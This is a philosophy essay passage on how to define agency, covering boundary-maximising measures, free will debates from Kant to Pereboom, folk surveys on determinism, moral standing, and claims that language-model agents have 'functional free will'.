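One way to avoid choosing a boundary by hand is to pick the one that maximizes some measure. Albantakis and colleagues did this for their simulated creatures, using integrated information (Φ).

An example from physics shows how such a rule can work. Two trolleys, each with a mass of 1 kilogram, roll in the same direction along a track at 3 and 5 metres per second. Relative to the track, their total kinetic energy is ½ × 3² + ½ × 5² = 17 joules. Relative to an observer moving with them at 4 metres per second, each trolley moves at 1 metre per second, and their total energy is 1 joule. This is the minimum over all frames, and every observer can calculate it, whatever their own frame. In the same way, the maximum of a measure over all boundaries doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary.

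Someone still has to choose the measure used to draw an agent's boundary. Suppose ten houses each have a heater run by a faultless controller, and the controllers are not connected to each other. A boundary around one controller contains 1 bit of influence over a heater, and a boundary around all ten contains 10 bits. Maximising total influence would make the whole street count as a single agent, and then the whole town. The average per controller is 1 bit in both cases, so maximising the average wouldn't favour either boundary. Φ avoids this problem because it is zero for unconnected parts, but it also left the simulated creatures' sensors and motors outside the agent.

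Someone also has to specify which frames to search for the maximum. Physical theory does this for the trolleys, since any steady speed along the track gives a legitimate frame, but no theory lists the legitimate variables for describing Ana or a river. Kenton and colleagues give some guidance by requiring that one can say how to measure and set each variable, and that no value of one variable logically excludes a value of another. These conditions rule out the rock's supposed goal of being a rock, because no experimenter can set that variable to a different value and still have a rock to test. They don't rule out the two-variable river model, since an engineer can change both the branch and the height.

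If only the boundary with the highest value encloses an agent, then agents also cannot contain other agents. Barzegar and colleagues count both an ant and an anthill as agents, and MacDermott and colleagues include football teams, but under this rule a team and its players could not both be agents. Accepting every boundary that scores higher than slightly larger and slightly smaller ones would allow both, but it would require a way to decide which boundaries differ only slightly.

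Maximising therefore replaces many separate decisions about boundaries with a decision about the measure and the permitted frames. This is an improvement because one can test a measure on clear cases before using it on disputed ones. For example, a measure that merges all of a town's heating controllers into one agent is wrong, regardless of what it implies about disputed cases such as bacteria.

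## Whether the definition changes the subject

A measure could sort every clear case correctly by tracking something that merely accompanies agency, rather than agency itself. Immanuel Kant raised a similar complaint about freedom in 1788. Some philosophers held that a person acts freely if her own desires and ideas cause her action, rather than some outside force. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge". He thought it gave people no more freedom than a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up. For Kant, it makes no difference that a person's inner causes are thoughts while the turnspit's are mechanical, because both follow from earlier events that are no longer in anyone's power.

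William James made a similar complaint in an 1884 lecture. He said that his opponents, whom he called "soft determinists", used "freedom" to mean things nobody disputes, such as acting without outside constraint. He called this a "quagmire of evasion" because it obscured the real question of whether the future was already fixed. When James considered walking home by Divinity Avenue or by Oxford Street, he wanted to know whether both walks were really possible, a question that no definition could settle. He was willing to say "chance" instead of "freedom", because anyone who says "chance" gives up any claim to control the outcome.

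Both complaints carry over to agency. The informational definition depends on states inside a system, regardless of where they came from. It also applies to a heating controller, which is essentially a turnspit with a sensor. Helen Steward could say that defenders of the definition have kept the word "agency" but dropped what it stood for, a power to settle what happens next. They could answer that information really does have influence, whatever anyone calls it. But they would still need a reason to call it "agency", and that reason depends on what they want a definition to do.

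### What a definition is for

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. If people refuse to call anyone in a deterministic world an agent, then a dictionary definition that counts someone there as an agent is false.

Chemists had a different aim when they identified water with H₂O. They were looking for a natural kind, a group of things that behave alike because they share an underlying structure. Ordinary speakers can be wrong about what belongs to such a group, as people were when they counted whales as fish. Eagle predicts that everyone would go on calling animals agents even if physicists proved determinism. This fits the chemists' aim, because "agent" would refer to the animals themselves, whatever theory people held about them. But a search for a natural kind can fail. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ chemically.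 Agency may be more like jade than like water. A bacterium maintains itself but hardly changes its policy when its actions have new effects, while a learning program may change its policy readily without maintaining itself. If such features keep turning up separately, the systems that have them may share only the influence of information, which is also present in rivers.

A definition can also replace a vague concept with a more exact one. Rudolf Carnap called this "explication" and gave the example of replacing warmth with temperature. The two sometimes conflict, as when a metal railing feels colder than the wooden fence beside it but a thermometer shows the same reading for both, and we then go by the thermometer. People don't accuse physicists of changing the subject, because temperature serves nearly every purpose that "warmth" did and also predicts when water will freeze.

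Kagan and colleagues seem to want to replace the ordinary meaning of "agency", since they propose to describe any two systems with the same informational properties in the same words. Yet they also argue that some accounts of agency are too broad because most people wouldn't call a thermostat a true agent. That objection counts much less against a replacement definition than against a report of ordinary usage, because a replacement may depart from what people say about thermostats.

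If the definition is meant to replace the ordinary concept of agency, the charge of subterfuge depends on whether the new concept can serve the same purposes. People use the idea of agency to explain behaviour, and the causal influence of information serves that purpose well. They also use it to decide whom to hold responsible and, sometimes, whose interests to consider.

### What people say about determinism

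Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate have claimed that common sense supports them, usually without testing the claim. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) reports surveys of undergraduates who had not studied the problem. The researchers avoided the word "determinism" because in early trials many students took it to mean the opposite of free will. They described a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at an exact time, and he does. Most students thought such a computer impossible, but the researchers asked them to suppose that it existed and to say whether Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Other students read that he saved a child or went jogging. In another story, genes and upbringing completely cause the values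 of twins, Fred and Barney, who grow up in different families. Each finds a wallet, and Fred keeps his while Barney returns his.

Most students said that Jeremy and the twins acted of their own free will. Most of those asked whether Jeremy could have chosen not to rescue the child said he could not, so some people may think, as Harry Frankfurt did, that freedom doesn't require alternatives. But the two questions went to different groups of only about 20 students each.

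In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) found that whether people think determinism rules out moral responsibility depends on how the question is asked. They told students at the University of Utah about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything, and Universe B, where earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90% thought that our universe is more like B. Some students were then asked whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and most said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Most of them said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

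Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference, so they compared people's judgements of two concrete crimes in Universe A. A clear majority said that a rapist could be fully responsible, while most said that a tax cheat could not. They think strong feelings probably distort people's judgement in such cases, but they leave open whether feelings are part of how people judge responsibility properly. When they pointed out the contradiction to 19 students and asked which answer to keep, 10 chose the abstract one and 9 still held Bill fully responsible.

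A much larger survey, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), had 5,268 participants in twenty countries. About half read a version of Bill's story. The rest read about Martin, who decides by himself to kill his friend. If he had decided against it, scientists would have used a chip in his brain to change his mind.

| Study | Case | Judgement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
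| Nahmias and colleagues | Jeremy robs a bank | Acted of his own free will | 76% (16 of 21) |
| Nahmias and colleagues | Jeremy saves a child | Acted of his own free will | 68% (15 of 22) |
| Nahmias and colleagues | Jeremy saves a child | Could have chosen not to | 38% (8 of 21) |
| Nahmias and colleagues | Fred and Barney find wallets | Both acted of their own free will | 76% (26 of 34) |
| Nichols and Knobe | Anyone in Universe A | Can be fully responsible | 14% |
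| Nichols and Knobe | Bill burns down his house | Is fully responsible | 72% |
| Nichols and Knobe | Bill stabs his family (a shorter story) | Can be fully responsible | 50% |
| *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* | Bill blows up his house | Acted freely | 47% |
| *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* | Martin kills his friend | Acted freely | 82% |

Participants in the international survey gave Bill average ratings of 3.3 for control, but 4.7 for blame and 5.0 for deserved punishment, on a scale from 1 to 7. It seems that many people will blame someone they don't think is in control. In Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, participants judged Martin freer and more blameworthy than Bill, but in most of the Asian samples they blamed the two men about equally.

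The main difficulty is that people may not understand the stories. In the international survey, 31% of those who read about Bill denied afterwards that earlier events had brought about the murder, although the story stated that they had. The researchers left these participants out of the main analysis. Others accept the causes but misunderstand what they imply. In 2014 Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias reported that many participants who saw determinism as a threat to free will also thought that, in a deterministic universe, people's beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do. Determinism doesn't imply this, but people may sincerely believe that such a universe would be like that. The question Knobe (2025) asks in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* is therefore still open.

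Newer work has not settled the question. *What does "free will" mean?* (2025) asked 197 Americans about people whose behaviour had causes they couldn't control. Most participants granted free will to people influenced by their preferences, genes, brain function or advertising, and denied it only to someone under a drug that compels obedience. But an influence can shape behaviour without determining it. *Folk Intuitions on Free Will*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports that a 2018 project replicated an earlier study by Nichols, with an effect size of 0.44 compared with the original 0.75. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, a systematic review of the psychological research, calls the results on determinism inconclusive.

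A more basic limitation here is that none of the survey questions was about agency. In each story a man robs, rescues or kills, so the researchers have already assumed that he acts. A participant who denies that Bill acted freely hasn't denied that Bill killed his family. The answers therefore can't decide between the informational definition and Steward's view that nobody acts in a deterministic world.

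Murray and Nahmias found that some people take determinism to mean that beliefs and desires have no effects. This misunderstanding comes closest to showing that the definition changes the subject, because someone who believes this about Universe A might well conclude that nobody there does anything. But that conclusion would support the informational definition, since it assumes that acting requires one's inner states to make a difference. The person would be wrong only about whether determinism prevents this. A better test would first make sure participants know that Jeremy would have stayed at home if he had believed the vault was empty, then ask whether he robbed the bank or the robbery merely happened through him.

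### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility uses the same kind of counterfactual as the informational definition. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that actually led to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is her own and responds to reasons. To find out whether it responds to reasons, one keeps the mechanism the same, changes the reasons, and asks what the person would do. For the judge with a surgeon's device in his head, this means keeping the device idle. The informational definition had to be amended in the same way to count him as acting at all.

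Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. A responsible person must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. A driver who would see a £100 fine as a reason not to park somewhere, but not a £200 one, doesn't meet this standard. The standard for acting is met if, in at least one possible situation, the process that led to her action would lead her to act differently because she had good reason to. Alfred Mele objected that the standard for acting is too low. A man might be so afraid of leaving his house that only a fire would get him out, and he hardly seems responsible for missing a wedding next door.

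Measuring influence in bits doesn't capture Fischer and Ravizza's account. Suppose a woman has good reason to go out on half of all days, and always does the opposite. Her reasons and her behaviour share 1 bit of information, but she isn't responding to them as reasons. Suppose a man goes out on one in a hundred of the days when he has good reason to, and never otherwise. His reasons and his behaviour share only about 0.005 bits, yet he meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition on acting. The definition does supply a necessary condition for responding to reasons. If no change in a person's reasons would change what she does, with any backup device held idle, then she doesn't respond to reasons.

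Fischer and Ravizza also make responsibility depend on a person's history. The mechanism behind her actions must become her own, which happens when she comes to see herself, on the basis of evidence, as a fair target for praise and blame. Ludwig's person who came into existence five minutes ago would be an agent under the informational definition but, on Fischer and Ravizza's account, probably not yet responsible for anything.

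### Basic desert

Derk Pereboom agrees that responding to reasons matters, but denies that it makes anyone deserve blame in the basic sense, that is, simply for having knowingly done wrong. His four-case argument is meant to show that people whose actions are causally determined can't deserve such blame, whatever other conditions they meet. He doesn't think that chance helps either. In his view, only an agent who causes her decisions as a substance, as in Roderick Chisholm's account, could deserve it, and our best physical theories give us no reason to believe that such agents exist.

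If Pereboom is right, adding indeterminism to the definition of agency would not make blame deserved. He still accepts forward-looking forms of responsibility. One can confront a wrongdoer to protect others, repair a relationship or help her become better, and can detain a dangerous person for the kind of reason that justifies quarantine. Confronting people for these purposes makes sense only if what they hear can change what they do, so it relies on the kind of influence that the informational definition describes.

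Many compatibilists think that determined people can deserve blame in the basic sense too, and the surveys give them some support. In pilot studies by Nahmias and colleagues, participants agreed almost unanimously that someone whose brain another person had manipulated was neither free nor responsible, whereas most held Jeremy responsible. So they distinguished manipulation from determinism, though Pereboom sees no relevant difference between them. This shows only that people make the distinction, and Pereboom could answer that they haven't thought about what would justify it.

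### Agents and subjects of experience

To have moral standing is to matter morally for one's own sake. Something can be an agent, which acts, without being a subject of experience, which feels, and the reverse is also possible. A surgical patient who wakes up while a drug still paralyses her feels the knife but can't move, and nobody thinks she has lost her moral standing. A firefighting drone may act without feeling anything. Most measures of influence aren't meant to measure feeling. Integrated information is an exception, because it comes from a theory of consciousness.

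Peter Singer has given the best-known argument that moral standing requires experience. He argues that a stone has no interests because nothing we do to it could affect its welfare, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer. If a drone feels nothing, smashing it may wrong its owner but apparently not the drone.

Others think agency can be enough for a being to count morally. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan (not the Kagan of the three classes of information processing) argued in 2019 that a being with goals and preferences would count even if it felt nothing, because one could still thwart what it was trying to do. People who think well-being is getting what you want have a further reason to agree. Suppose Ana wants her sister to recover, and the sister does, but Ana never hears of it. On their view, Ana's life has gone better, although she feels no different.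 Her case suggests that a satisfied desire can be good for someone who doesn't feel the satisfaction. But Ana is conscious, so her case doesn't show that anything can be good for a being that never feels anything.

Whichever side is right, the low degree of agency that a controller has can't be enough for moral standing, because otherwise switching off a heating system would wrong it. Someone who grounds standing in agency therefore has to say how much agency it takes, or what kind. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treated agency and consciousness as two possible routes to moral standing for AI systems, but they meant "robust" agency, which involves capacities such as planning and reasoning. Self-maintenance would be a different requirement. Paul Taylor argued in 1986 that every living thing deserves moral consideration because it has a good of its own. That includes a bacterium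 that must find food to survive, so anyone who accepts his argument has a moral reason, however slight, not to kill bacteria by boiling pond water.

Kagan and colleagues say that their requirement to describe informationally equal systems in the same words concerns only description and doesn't imply that the systems are morally equal. They also warn that people who infer agency from outward behaviour alone may then credit a system with responsibility or moral standing that it lacks.

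### "Functional free will" in language models

Some philosophers have applied accounts of this kind to AI systems and used the stronger term "free will". Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, considers language models combined with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. Drawing on Dennett and List, he says that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. He concludes that two examples, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and a fictional drone called Spitenik, both have "functional" free will. His reason, as quoted in The Debrief, is that one has to assume such systems have free will in order to understand and predict them.

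Others reason similarly. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) describes a test that would show free will in a "pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense". In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) combines Dennett's compatibilism with Shannon's information theory and stresses responsiveness to reasons.

Usefulness for prediction is a fair reason to treat a system as an agent in Dennett's sense, but a weaker reason to credit it with alternatives, since the incompatibilist's objection to List's account of human choice applies here too. Some philosophers doubt that such systems are agents at all. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier responds to Luciano Floridi, but her proposal also bears on Martela. She would reserve "agent" for systems that things can be "up to" and that act autonomously, which is closer to how philosophers of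 action use the word.

Martela's practical advice doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. He wants AI developers to know enough moral philosophy to teach their systems to choose well in difficult situations. The systems must respond to what they are taught for this to work, but they don't have to be capable of deserving blame.

Martela can also answer Kant and James by pointing to the adjective "functional", which shows that he doesn't mean the kind of freedom they had in mind. But the adjective is easily dropped. His own university announced the work under the title *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, and The Debrief wrote that these systems "already possess free will".
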